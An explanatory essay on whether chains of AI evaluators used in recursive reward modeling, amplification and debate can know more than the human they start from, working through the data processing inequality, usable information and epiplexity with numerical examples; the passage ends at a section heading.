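# Can a chain of evaluators know more than the human it starts from? The argument from information theory

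## The argument that a chain of evaluators cannot know more than its base

Recursive evaluation is the practice of using AI systems, themselves products of human judgment, to help people judge work that they cannot judge well alone. Developers need it because much of a language model's training relies on human ratings. People score or compare the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that score well. This works for a short answer but works badly for a long research report or a large program, where a flaw may take days to find.

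Suppose a person rates short answers to factual questions. A reward model learns from these ratings to predict the rating a person would give. The person then rates longer work, such as a forty-page report, with help from the reward model, which scores each paragraph and points out the weak ones. The person's ratings of reports can train a second reward model, which helps the person rate even longer work.

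An evaluation chain is a series of evaluators in which each one trains, assists or checks the next. Its base evaluator is the human or weak model whose judgments the whole chain ultimately depends on. The target is what an evaluation should get right, such as whether a proof is valid or which of two answers a person would endorse.

Several research proposals have this structure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modeling, in which an agent that learned from human feedback at one stage helps the user evaluate outcomes while training the next stage's agent. For example, when training an agent to write fantasy novels, it is impractical for the user to read a whole novel for every training signal, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace the characters. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying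 weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, the person combines the answers, and the model learns to produce the combined answer directly. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two models argue for rival answers and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) analyses a more recent variant, nested scalable oversight, in which trusted models oversee a stronger untrusted model, which then joins the overseers for the next round.

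Researchers hope that the end of the chain will be better than its start. Irving and colleagues conjectured that well-played debate yields honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge", and Christiano and colleagues hoped for an agent that behaves like an exponentially large team of copies of the human. But Christiano and colleagues also stressed that amplification has no external objective. Nothing outside the process measures what a good answer is, and the goal is defined only by how the human combines the answers to subquestions. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, seems to show that if everything the later evaluators know about the target came from the person at the start, they cannot know more about it than that person did.

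### Measuring what an evaluator knows

Information theory measures knowledge by the uncertainty it removes. The entropy of an unknown quantity X is the uncertainty about X before anyone has looked, and Sudan and Kim (2006), in *Transmission of Information*, give the standard formula:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum is over the possible values of X, and entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the formula as an average. An outcome of probability p removes log(1/p) bits of uncertainty when it occurs, so rarer outcomes remove more. Entropy is the average amount of uncertainty an observer loses by learning the value of X. A fair yes/no question has an entropy of 1 bit. A question whose answer is "yes" nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because an observer can already guess the answer fairly well.

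Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who has seen Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is never negative, and it is symmetric, meaning Y has as much information about X as X has about Y. Tulsiani (2025) adds in *Information and Coding Theory* that, unlike correlation, it makes sense for any two random variables, even when they take different kinds of values. This matters for evaluation chains because we want to compare a truth (whether the answer is right or wrong) with a set of ratings, and then with the several million numerical weights of a reward model.

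The theorem also requires three variables to form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z, which means that X and Z are independent once Y is fixed. Informally, Z was produced from Y without any other information about X. Xie's *Lecture 4* gives a simple case in which a noisy process flips a binary digit with some probability, and a second noisy process corrupts the result. In the rating example, X is whether the answers are correct, Y is the person's ratings, and Z is the reward model. They form a Markov chain if the ratings were the only part of the model's training connected to whether the answers were correct.

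The argument still holds when training involves chance. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, combine the random starting weights, the random order of examples and the random sampling of outputs into one extra variable. This variable is unrelated to the target, so adding it to the data adds no information about the target.

To establish a Markov chain, one must check that the outside inputs add no information about the answers even when combined with the ratings, which is a stricter test than checking that each input is uninformative on its own. Suppose someone stores the ratings in scrambled form, reversing each one or not according to a secret coin toss. The list of coin tosses alone is no evidence about the answers, but anyone who also has the scrambled ratings can use it to recover the original ratings. Tulsiani works through the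 arithmetic with two independent fair bits and a third bit that records whether they differ. The first two share no information until the third is known, and then they share a full bit.

### The data processing inequality

The theorem itself is short. If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Processing Y cannot produce something with more information about X than Y had. This result, the data-processing inequality, has been the method of choice for proving impossibility results in information theory and many other fields, according to *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015).

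The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, by which one can count the information in a pair of variables one variable at a time, in either order. Counting what Y and Z together reveal about X gives two expressions for the same quantity:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

In the first line, I(X;Z|Y) is what Z adds for someone who already has Y. In a Markov chain this is zero, because Z and X are independent once Y is fixed. Setting the two lines equal then leaves

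I(X;Z) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|Z)

and since mutual information is never negative, conditional or not, I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;Y).

The last equation also gives the exact size of the loss, I(X;Y|Z), which is the information about the target that someone with the reward model could still gain from the original ratings. When this is zero, nothing is lost, and statisticians call Z a sufficient statistic. Polyanskiy and Wu mention that any one-to-one relabelling has this property. Some drastic summaries have it too. For example, the number of heads in a thousand tosses is as useful as the full list for estimating a coin's bias. A well-built reward model might therefore keep nearly all the information the ratings contain about the target, but it cannot add any.

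In a longer chain, if each evaluator learns only from the one before it, the inequality applies at every link, so information about the target cannot increase along the chain.

### A human who is right 80% of the time

Suppose a human judges fair yes/no questions and is right 80% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. Before the verdict there is 1 bit of uncertainty. After it, the odds are 80 to 20, which is an entropy of 0.722 bits. The verdict has supplied the difference, 0.278 bits. (It is worth pausing on how small this is. A judge who is right four times out of five removes little more than a quarter of the uncertainty.)

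Suppose a model learns to reproduce the human's verdicts and matches them 90% of the time, with errors that are independent of whether the human was right. The model is correct when the human is right and it copies the verdict faithfully (0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases), or when the human is wrong and it miscopies (0.2 × 0.1 = 2%). Its accuracy is therefore 74%, and each of its verdicts carries 0.173 bits of information about the correct one.

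The model is right where its human teacher was wrong on 2% of questions, but it is wrong where the teacher was right on 8%. Nothing in the model's output distinguishes the two groups. Someone who looked only at the 2% could easily mistake those cases for evidence that the model has surpassed the human.

A second model that copies the first with the same 90% fidelity is right 69.2% of the time and has 0.109 bits. The tenth copy in such a line is right 53% of the time and has about 0.003 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu prove a sharper version of the theorem for this kind of noise, in which a copy that errs with probability δ keeps at most a fraction (1 − 2δ)² of the information, whatever the earlier stages looked like. With δ at 10% the fraction is 64%, so the first copy could have had no more than 0.178 bits, and it had 0.173. Information in a chain of imperfect copies thus shrinks at least geometrically.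 Leike and colleagues left open whether errors in recursive reward modeling would accumulate like this or whether training could be set up so that small mistakes disappear. The data processing inequality doesn't settle this, because it only shows that information can't grow along the chain.

### From bits to decisions

People who use an evaluator care whether its verdicts are right, and one evaluator can supply more bits than another while being right less often. Suppose a judge recognises the answer with certainty on 40% of questions and has no idea about the rest. It supplies 0.4 bits per question, compared with 0.278 for the human in the example. If it has to guess on the other 60%, though, it is right only 70% of the time overall, which is less often than the human. So it is fair to ask whether the inequality has any consequence for decisions.

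The best rule for guessing X from the original Y does at least as well as the best rule for guessing X from the copy Z, and possibly better. Tran and Kiela (2026) prove this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* for a team of models that pass each other summaries of a longer text. Someone who has Y can generate a copy by the same process that made Z, noise included, and apply the best rule for Z to it. The error rate is then the same as it would be with Z itself, so the best rule for Y can't do worse. The same argument works if some mistakes matter more than others.

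This is the decision form of the inequality. The best decision based on the copy cannot beat the best decision based on the original. Polyanskiy and Wu note that the optimal rule is to choose the most probable answer given what one has observed, which may not be the answer the human gave. A person who is wrong 80% of the time supplies the same amount of information as one who is right 80% of the time, and anyone who knows the first person's error rate can reverse their verdicts and be right 80% of the time.

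A more realistic case is a rater who is impressed by padding. Suppose this rater judges 90% of short answers correctly but only 30% of long ones, and half the answers are long. The verdicts are then right 60% of the time. A reward model whose designers know about the weakness can keep the verdicts on short answers, reverse them on long ones, and reach 80%. This is twenty points better than the rater, but it violates no theorem. The ceiling is the best accuracy attainable from the verdicts and the visible length of each answer, which is 80% in this case.

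A chain can also improve on a judge whose errors are random. If the 80% judge gives three verdicts on each question and the errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. The inequality still holds, because the original is now three verdicts per question rather than one. Irving and colleagues allow for this when they write that a model which imitates human answers cannot go beyond its training data "except by removing unsystematic errors".

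Such corrections have two limits. First, someone has to know the bias, and the ratings alone may not reveal it. A designer who discovered it by checking a sample against an answer key has used information from outside the ratings. Second, if a rater gives the same spread of ratings to correct answers and to subtly wrong ones, no rule that uses only the ratings can tell the two apart, however many ratings there are.

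### The premises

With the theorem in place, the argument against recursive evaluation takes four lines.

1. The chain is closed: nothing about the target enters after the base evaluator's judgments.
2. The base evaluator contributes a fixed set of judgments.
3. To know more about the target is to have more mutual information with it.
4. Therefore no later evaluator in the chain knows more about the target than the base evaluator's judgments contain.

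The argument is valid. Given the premises, the conclusion is just the data processing inequality, applied once per link.

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes a version of this argument about models that learn from human labels, rankings or demonstrations. The target determines the human signal and the signal determines the trained model, so the model can have no more information about the target than the signal had. The paper then uses rate–distortion theory, which gives the smallest number of bits needed to keep average error below a given level. If the human signal has fewer bits than the task requires, the model's error has a floor that a larger model or more computing power will not lower. The paper's relevant claim for evaluation chains is that signals models generate themselves can smooth out some of the noise in human labels but add nothing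 fundamentally new about the target.

The paper's most general theorem partly assumes the positive error floor it derives, because one of its premises is that the model which best fits the human signals is strictly worse on the true target than the best model available. A sceptic would want that premise justified. The rate–distortion version is better, since it assumes only that the human signals carry fewer bits than the task requires. The experiment on real preference data adds little, so the argument rests on the mathematics. Reward models trained on human labels alone picked the right answer out of a pair between 40% and 44% of the time, which is below the 50% expected by chance, so it is hard to attribute their errors to a limit on human information.

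The mathematics is sound, and the serious replies leave it alone. They deny one of the premises.

Most of the practical objections are that the chain is not closed. A chain is open if a later evaluator can run an experiment, look something up, ask someone else, or examine answers from a stronger model that has information of its own. The bound then no longer depends on the base evaluator alone. Supporters of the argument accept this. Rodriguez Dominguez states closure as his first assumption, and finds that the floor drops or vanishes when program execution or document retrieval supplies independent information about the target. Li and colleagues, who apply the inequality to models that train on their own output, make the same distinction between closed and open loops. The remaining dispute is over how many real systems are closed.

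Other replies deny that the base evaluator's judgments are a fixed set. In the running example, the person who rated short answers later rates reports with help, and those ratings are new. In amplification and debate, the later evaluators also choose what to show the human, so the judgments that the chain rests on depend on what the chain has already done. Collecting more ratings of the old kind is a weaker reply. *The Alignment Bottleneck (2025)* derives a lower bound on error that a larger dataset alone cannot overcome while the channel capacity of human feedback (the most information that one use of it can carry) stays the same.

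The premise about knowledge is the least conspicuous of the three, and perhaps the most doubtful. Mutual information measures what an ideal reasoner with unlimited computation could learn from the data. Such a reasoner could tell from the text of a proof whether the proof is valid, without any human judgment. People and models have limited computation, so one reply holds that evaluation should be based on usable information, which is what a reasoner with such limits can extract. The blogger kronosapiens makes a similar point: analysis adds nothing to the measurements, but it puts them into a form that people can work with. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), who doubt that language models can improve themselves without limit, accept the inequality as a ceiling but allow that different search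 procedures make different parts of the same information accessible to a finite learner. Tran and Kiela prove that one model with the full text can do at least as well as a team passing summaries, but they expect the team to catch up, and sometimes win, when the single model makes poor use of a long text.

### Three senses of "exceed"

Much of the disagreement about whether a chain can exceed its base comes from people meaning different things by the word.

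One meaning of "knowing more" is giving **more accurate verdicts**, so that the later evaluator is right more often than the human was. This is the weakest sense, and the inequality does little to prevent it, because people's stated verdicts usually fall well short of what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the same material. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes two sources of human error. Sometimes the examples shown to people leave out part of the situation, and then no amount of care would give the right rating. In other cases everything needed is available in principle, but using it would take more research and effort than anyone can manage. For example, a rater who misses a wrong sum on page 31 of a report has all the evidence needed to catch it, so an evaluator that adds up the figures will do better without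 any new information.

Another is **more facts about the world**. The later evaluator would know something that the base evaluator's judgments, and the material they concern, leave undetermined. An example is whether a drug trial described in a report really took place, when a true account and an invented one would read the same. The inequality applies fully here, so neither rereading the report nor using a longer chain of models to reread it will help. Irving and colleagues give the plainest case when they point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

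The remaining sense is **greater fidelity to what people want**, and here it is unclear what exceeding the base would mean. The forum post *Human AI complementarity* argued that on questions of human values, humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI systems. A commenter disagreed, and its authors replied that the two sides were closer than they seemed. The answer depends largely on the target. If the target is the verdict a person gives today, the person is right by definition and a later evaluator can at best match it. If it is the verdict the person would give after a month of thought, today's verdict is only evidence about it, possibly poor evidence, and someone else with the same evidence might predict the considered verdict better than the person can now.

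The 90% copy's score depends on the target it is measured against. It scores 74% against the truth, where the human scores 80%, and 90% against the human's own verdicts, where the human scores 100%. If the developers improve the model by correcting some of the human's mistakes, its score against the truth goes up, but its score against the human's verdicts may well go down.

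## Why a hard evaluation may need computation and no further information

A later evaluator can get information about the target from the question itself, and sometimes it needs nothing else. For example, an ideal reasoner who has the text of a proof would learn nothing about its validity from a human rating. The argument against recursive evaluation leaves out the question and treats the base evaluator's judgments as the only source of information about the target.

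Arithmetic has simpler cases, such as one Pomerance (1996) recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves*. A school mathematics contest around 1960 allowed five minutes to factor the number 8,051. He was sure he could try every divisor up to the square root, about 90, in that time, but he spent a couple of minutes looking for a trick, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick was to notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

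The number on the contest paper already determined its factors, so no experiment or further document could have added any information about them. The contestants needed to do more searching. Someone who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third division, while someone with a proposed answer can check it with one multiplication. This difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one is called the generation-verification gap.

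In the notation of information theory, let Q be the question and X its answer. If the question fixes the answer, then H(X|Q) = 0, and the question has all the information about X that there is. The data processing inequality still applies to an evaluator Z that works from the question and the human's judgments Y:

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,Q) = H(X)

But H(X) is all of the original uncertainty, and no evaluator could remove more than that, so the bound is true but useless. The judge in the earlier example is right about 80% of fair yes/no questions and supplies 0.278 bits on each. If the questions ask whether a given number is prime, each question supplies the full bit by itself. An evaluator that reads the questions as well as the verdicts, and can do the arithmetic, may therefore be right every time, because the 0.278-bit limit applies only to an evaluator that works from the verdicts alone.

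Someone who knows how to do the arithmetic may still be unable to finish it in a reasonable time. According to Pomerance, most books in the middle of the twentieth century ignored the factoring of large numbers because it was "doable in principle". A *Scientific American* column of 1977 estimated that one 129-digit number would be safe from factoring for 40 quadrillion years. People factored it in 1994 using Pomerance's method, the quadratic sieve. In those seventeen years, people had found better methods and built faster machines, but nobody had learned a new fact about the number.

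Quick checking also has a limit. One multiplication can confirm that 8,051 has factors other than 1 and itself, but no single multiplication can confirm that 8,053 is prime. The method taught in school is to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89. Similarly, a rater can quickly confirm an error that someone has pointed out in a report, but cannot as quickly confirm that the report has no errors. Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover, make quick checking possible for some of these harder claims.

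### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers had noticed the same difficulty in logic, and *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) explains how it arises. The standard theory measures the information in a statement by how much the statement rules out, so a statement of probability p carries −log p bits. A logical truth rules out nothing, so it has probability 1 and carries 0 bits. A conclusion follows from some premises exactly when "if the premises, then the conclusion" is a logical truth, so a valid deduction never adds information. By this measure, a reader who knows the axioms of geometry gains no information from Pythagoras' theorem.

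In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka asked what the point of logic and mathematics would be if deduction gave us no new information in any sense. He called this problem a "scandal of deduction", a counterpart to the better-known scandal that nobody had justified induction.

Carl Hempel answered that a theorem can be "psychologically new" to someone who had not noticed that the axioms contained it. This is true, but the theory still doesn't account for what the person gained. Wittgenstein thought that in a suitable notation we could see by inspection that a conclusion follows. A truth table is such a notation for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". It lists every combination of true and false for the basic statements, and the conclusion follows if it is true on every row where all the premises are true. But the table doubles in length with each added statement, and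 with 100 statements it has about 10³⁰ rows.

Hintikka answered by distinguishing two kinds of information. The standard theory measures depth information, which deduction can't increase. In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic, no mechanical procedure can always calculate it. Surface information can always be calculated, and deduction can increase it. On this account, deduction in propositional logic is still uninformative, because truth tables provide a mechanical procedure for checking it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that such a procedure is little help if nobody has time to finish it. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no feasible method can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows, even in propositional logic.

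D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade deductions by the suppositions they need. Suppose we know that P or Q is true, that P implies R, and that Q implies R. To reach R, we suppose first that P is true and then that it is false, and find that R follows both times. Neither supposition was among the premises. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary assumptions virtual information, and they define a series of logics, each of which allows suppositions to be nested more deeply than the last. Each logic has a feasible procedure, though the computation required grows with the depth. Two evaluators with the same documents can therefore differ in what they know if one can follow a deeper argument than the other.

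The assumption behind the scandal is called logical omniscience, which means that whoever knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) describes the standard view as a theory of "ideal agents", which real agents approximate as their computing resources grow. Probability theory makes the same idealisation. A perfectly coherent reasoner must be certain that 83 divides 8,051, although a contestant with a minute left could sensibly be only 80% confident of it.

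### Information that a limited reader can use

To drop this idealisation, one has to say what the reader is able to do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe a reader by a set V of prediction rules. Each rule f takes the evidence y and assigns a probability to each possible value x of the target. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

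H_V(X|Y) = min over f in V of E[−log f[y](x)]

(Strictly this is an infimum, since there may be no single best rule.) The V-information from Y to X is the improvement that the evidence makes possible:

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

Here H_V(X) is the score of the best rule for a reader without the evidence. V must let the reader ignore the evidence, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the direction matters, so the formula has an arrow. For example, a reader who can multiply but not factor can work out the product from two primes but learns little about the primes from their product.

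Suppose an auditor must decide whether two ledger entries agree. Each entry is 0 or 1, set by a separate toss of a fair coin, and the auditor can only use rules that depend on one entry. Either entry alone leaves the odds of agreement even, so the usable information is 0 bits, although the mutual information between the pair and the answer is 1 bit. Now an assistant replaces the first entry with a mark that shows whether the two agree. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

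Xu and colleagues' main example is decrypting a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. Anyone with the public key and unlimited computation can recover the message, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. But for a reader who understands ordinary language and can't break the cipher, the encrypted text has almost no usable information about the label, while the plain text has plenty. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* applies the same reasoning to machine learning models, whose learned representation of an input can't have more Shannon information about the label than the input had, but can have more usable information.

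An evaluation chain can help a rater as the assistant helps the auditor. Let V be the judgments a rater can form in an hour. A forty-page report with its weak paragraphs marked may have far more V-information about its quality than the unmarked report, even if the marking was based only on the report.

One weakness of the definition is that it uses the best rule in V even if no one could find it. If a cipher always uses the same secret key, some fast rule has the key built in, and by this measure any reader whose V includes that rule can read the encrypted messages. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that V-information limits the time needed to use a rule but doesn't account for the time needed to discover it.

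### Unpredictability and structure

Finzi and colleagues make the reader pay for the rule. They consider programs P that run within a time limit T and assign a probability to every possible dataset D. The best program, P*, minimises a sum of two costs:

|P| + E[log 1/P(D)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the surprise that remains when the program predicts the data. Each part of the minimum gets its own name:

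S_T(D) = |P*| (epiplexity)

H_T(D) = E[log 1/P*(D)] (time-bounded entropy)

Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, measures the structure that an observer with limited time can learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. A long string of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability predicts it as well as anything can. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either. When Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities with neural networks, the time limit covers both training the network and using it.

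Their first result about processing concerns pseudorandom generators. Such a generator is a program G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, in such a way that no fast program can tell the result from coin tosses with more than a tiny advantage ε. The seed determines the output, so the output's Shannon entropy is only k bits. But for an observer limited to polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length,

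H_poly(output) − H_poly(seed) > n − k − nε − c

where c is a constant. With a seed of 256 bits and an output of a million, and ε small enough to ignore, a deterministic program has turned 256 bits of unpredictability into nearly a million.

The proof goes roughly as follows. Suppose a fast program predicted the generator's outputs t bits better than chance, by giving them probabilities of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n possible strings can have a probability this high, and a truly random string is among them with a chance of at most 2^−t. If the generator's outputs were among them noticeably more often, the program would serve as a fast test for telling the generator from coin tosses, and by definition no such test exists. Summing over all values of t limits the average saving to about one bit plus nε. (The definition might describe nothing at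 all. Pseudorandom generators exist only if some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which cryptographers assume but haven't proved.)

This shows that deterministic processing can raise a measure of information when the observer's time is limited. But that measure, time-bounded entropy, is the wrong one for evaluation. Someone who receives the million bits faces a harder prediction problem than someone who has the seed, but doesn't know more. Encrypting a report would raise its time-bounded entropy in the same way without improving the evaluation. Finzi and colleagues also prove that the epiplexity of the generator's output stays close to constant, so the output contains almost nothing to learn.

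Their experiment with cellular automata comes closer to what an evaluator needs. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. The researchers filled a row of 64 cells at random, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row and the rule fix the last row completely, so an ideal reasoner who knew the rule would have no uncertainty in any of these tasks. The models did very differently on the three rules:

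| Rule | Behaviour | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic, easy to reverse | Error fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Complex, with recurring patterns | Error kept falling as computation increased | Medium | High |

Rule 30 was unlearnable only at that budget. In a separate experiment with eight steps instead of 48, a model learned to predict rule 30 forwards as well as possible, but it never reached the best possible performance when predicting the first row from the last.

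With rule 54, the models seem to have learned shortcuts. The rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a model without enough computation to simulate every step can still predict a good deal by recognising these patterns. When models could write out the intermediate rows and had enough computation, simulating each step suddenly became the better method, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Much of what the weaker models had learned was a substitute for computation they couldn't do, and the same may be true of a good deal of human expertise.

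Finzi and colleagues found suggestive evidence in chess that such structure helps a model evaluate. They trained models on the same games in two formats, one with the moves first and the final position last, the other with the position first. The order doesn't change the Shannon information. But the position-first format is harder to predict, because the model has to infer how the position came about, and it had higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the two kinds of model solved chess puzzles about equally well. The position-first models were significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, so reordering the data produced a better evaluator without adding any games.

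This is one comparison in one game, and the researchers warn that epiplexity counts all learnable structure, whether or not it is relevant to a particular task. An evaluator could learn a lot about the prose style of reports without learning anything about their accuracy. The measure also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, notes that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the observer is given the simulator's code.

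### Whether the inequality survives

In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern concludes that the data processing inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because nobody can run the optimal inference algorithms it assumes. His example is a language model trained on games played by Stockfish, a powerful chess engine. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so the games add no information about that, but they give the model the results of the engine's search. A better-known example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman chess from the rules and games against itself.

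The blogger lydianottingham defends the inequality. She accepts the facts about decryption and learned representations but doesn't think they count against it, because information enters through the choice of processing function. Someone needed data to learn how to decrypt, or how to represent a sentence usefully, and the equations leave that data out. She adds that she isn't trained in the field and is highly uncertain.

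The best example lydianottingham gives comes from *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, in which Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) measure the information a learner can extract after seeing a limited number of examples. To show that processing can increase this quantity, they subtract the true average from every data point. She is right about this example, because the learner doesn't know the true average and the subtraction gives it a fact it lacked. Pimentel and Cotterell's own theorems also preserve the classical limit. Under a weak assumption, the learner's information never exceeds the mutual information, and with unlimited data the two converge if the learner's starting beliefs allow for the truth.

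She is less convincing on decryption, where she argues that someone who tries every possible decryption needs outside knowledge of the language to recognise the real message. That holds for many ciphers, but Xu and colleagues specified RSA with a known public key. Anyone with that key can encrypt each possible message until one matches the intercepted text, without knowing the language. Factoring is a clearer example. Someone can write the one-line procedure "divide by each prime in turn" before anybody chooses a number, so the procedure can't contain information about that number's factors.

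This suggests that we can settle such disputes by fixing the procedure before drawing the question. If the procedure still works, and nobody designed it using data about that kind of question, the gain came from computation. A language model trained on much of the internet doesn't meet this condition. When such a model improves on a human rater, the improvement may well come from its training data, and the chain was never closed to outside information.

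Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study a program that sorts points into two classes. Each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, in a space with a large number d of dimensions. The program estimates the centres from N labelled examples per class and assigns each new point to the nearer one. With unlimited examples it becomes the best possible classifier, and by the decision form of the inequality no processing of the points can improve on that. But they prove that when the classes have equal numbers of examples, a suitable processing step reduces the error for every finite N (in an approximation that is accurate in high dimensions). The step discards some dimensions but keeps the full distance between the centres, so it removes noise without losing signal.

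Their formula shows how large the effect can be. Take 2,000 dimensions, reduced to 1,000, with the centres three standard deviations apart:

| Labelled examples per class | Error without processing | Error with processing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

In experiments on noisy photographs, removing the noise before classification also helped. The benefit grew and then shrank as the number of labelled examples increased.

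To discard the right dimensions, one must know roughly which way the centres lie. Turgeman and Tirer show that a program can learn this from unlabelled points, but those points are also data. From them alone, the program can learn the line on which the two centres lie but not which centre belongs to which class. With a few labels as well, it can learn both. The list of secret coin tosses was similar, since it was no evidence alone but became evidence when combined with the scrambled ratings. By that strict test the chain is open, and lydianottingham's accounting is correct even though processing helps a classifier that is very nearly ideal.

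This kind of openness is easy to arrange, though. In an evaluation chain, the unlabelled points would be reports that nobody has rated. They contain no human judgments of quality, but they may make a small number of ratings much more useful.

The inequality still holds. Xu and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as "invalidating" the theorem, because the theorem is about mutual information, and V-information is a different quantity. But the argument against recursive evaluation also assumes that knowing more about a target means having more mutual information with it. This assumption is false for questions that determine their own answers. The contestants learned the factors of their number without gaining any mutual information with them, because the number determined its factors from the start.

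### Would unlimited thinking settle it?

Let E be everything the evaluator may consult, including the question, the material, the earlier human judgments and any background knowledge. If H(X|E) is zero, unlimited thinking time would settle the evaluation task without new observations. The inequality then allows for a perfect evaluator, and anything the chain lacks is computation. If H(X|E) is greater than zero, that much uncertainty will remain however long anyone thinks.

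A single report can raise both kinds of question. Two that pass the test are whether the figures on page 31 add up and whether the conclusion follows from the tables. The question of whether the drug trial took place fails if an invented account would read the same. The question of whether a quotation is accurate passes only if the evaluator has the original, so one must decide what belongs in E before applying the test. For human preferences, one must also decide beforehand whether the target is the person's present verdict or their considered one.

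Unlimited time must also mean a finite amount of time, however long. Nobody can discover that a program runs forever just by running it, and no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Most practical evaluations avoid this problem because they are bounded. Checking a written formal proof takes a finite number of steps, and so does testing a program on every input up to a fixed size if each run has a time limit.

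Passing the test does not guarantee that the answer can be computed in practice. Rule 30 passes, but the models in the experiment made no progress on it. The 129-digit number already passed in 1977, when the published estimate of the time needed to factor it was 40 quadrillion years.

Many tasks can be only partly solved by more computation. Suppose an evaluator must predict whether a drug will succeed in its next trial, and an ideal reasoner with all the existing data would put the chance at 70%. A hurried expert might say 50%, and a chain of evaluators that reads the data more carefully might reach 70% without new observations. A 70% chance still leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty, which only the trial can remove.

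## Dividing a question into steps the base evaluator can judge

Some evaluations are too much for one person only because they take more computation than that person has time for, and other people with the same abilities can do the rest. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research group that studied how to delegate reasoning, describes hypothetical workers who have 15 minutes each. In the simplest arrangement, each worker continues from the previous worker's notes. In a more flexible one, each worker can also write subquestions for other workers to answer.

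Suppose a worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5,019?" and can't multiply numbers that long. She asks for 300 × 5,019, and another worker replies 1,505,700. She also asks for 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019, receives 250,950 and 5,019, and adds the three replies to get 1,761,669. The worker who received 300 × 5,019 may have asked for 3 × 5,019 and put two zeros on the end of the reply. Each worker sees only one question and the replies to any subquestions they asked. To ensure the process ends, Ought suggests giving each question a budget of calls, which the worker divides among the subquestions.

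Without the budget, the arrangement becomes HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Paul Christiano's name for a human who answers questions by consulting copies of the same human, each of whom can consult further copies. HCH is an idealisation, but a model can stand in for the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human who answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), give the human the improved M, and repeat.

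If the imitation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree. The first model would answer like the human alone, and the second like a human who can consult copies that work alone. With three subquestions per person, the tenth model would answer like a team of 29,524 people. Real imitation is imperfect, and a model's capacity limits how well it can answer, however large the team it imitates.

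### What simple steps can compute

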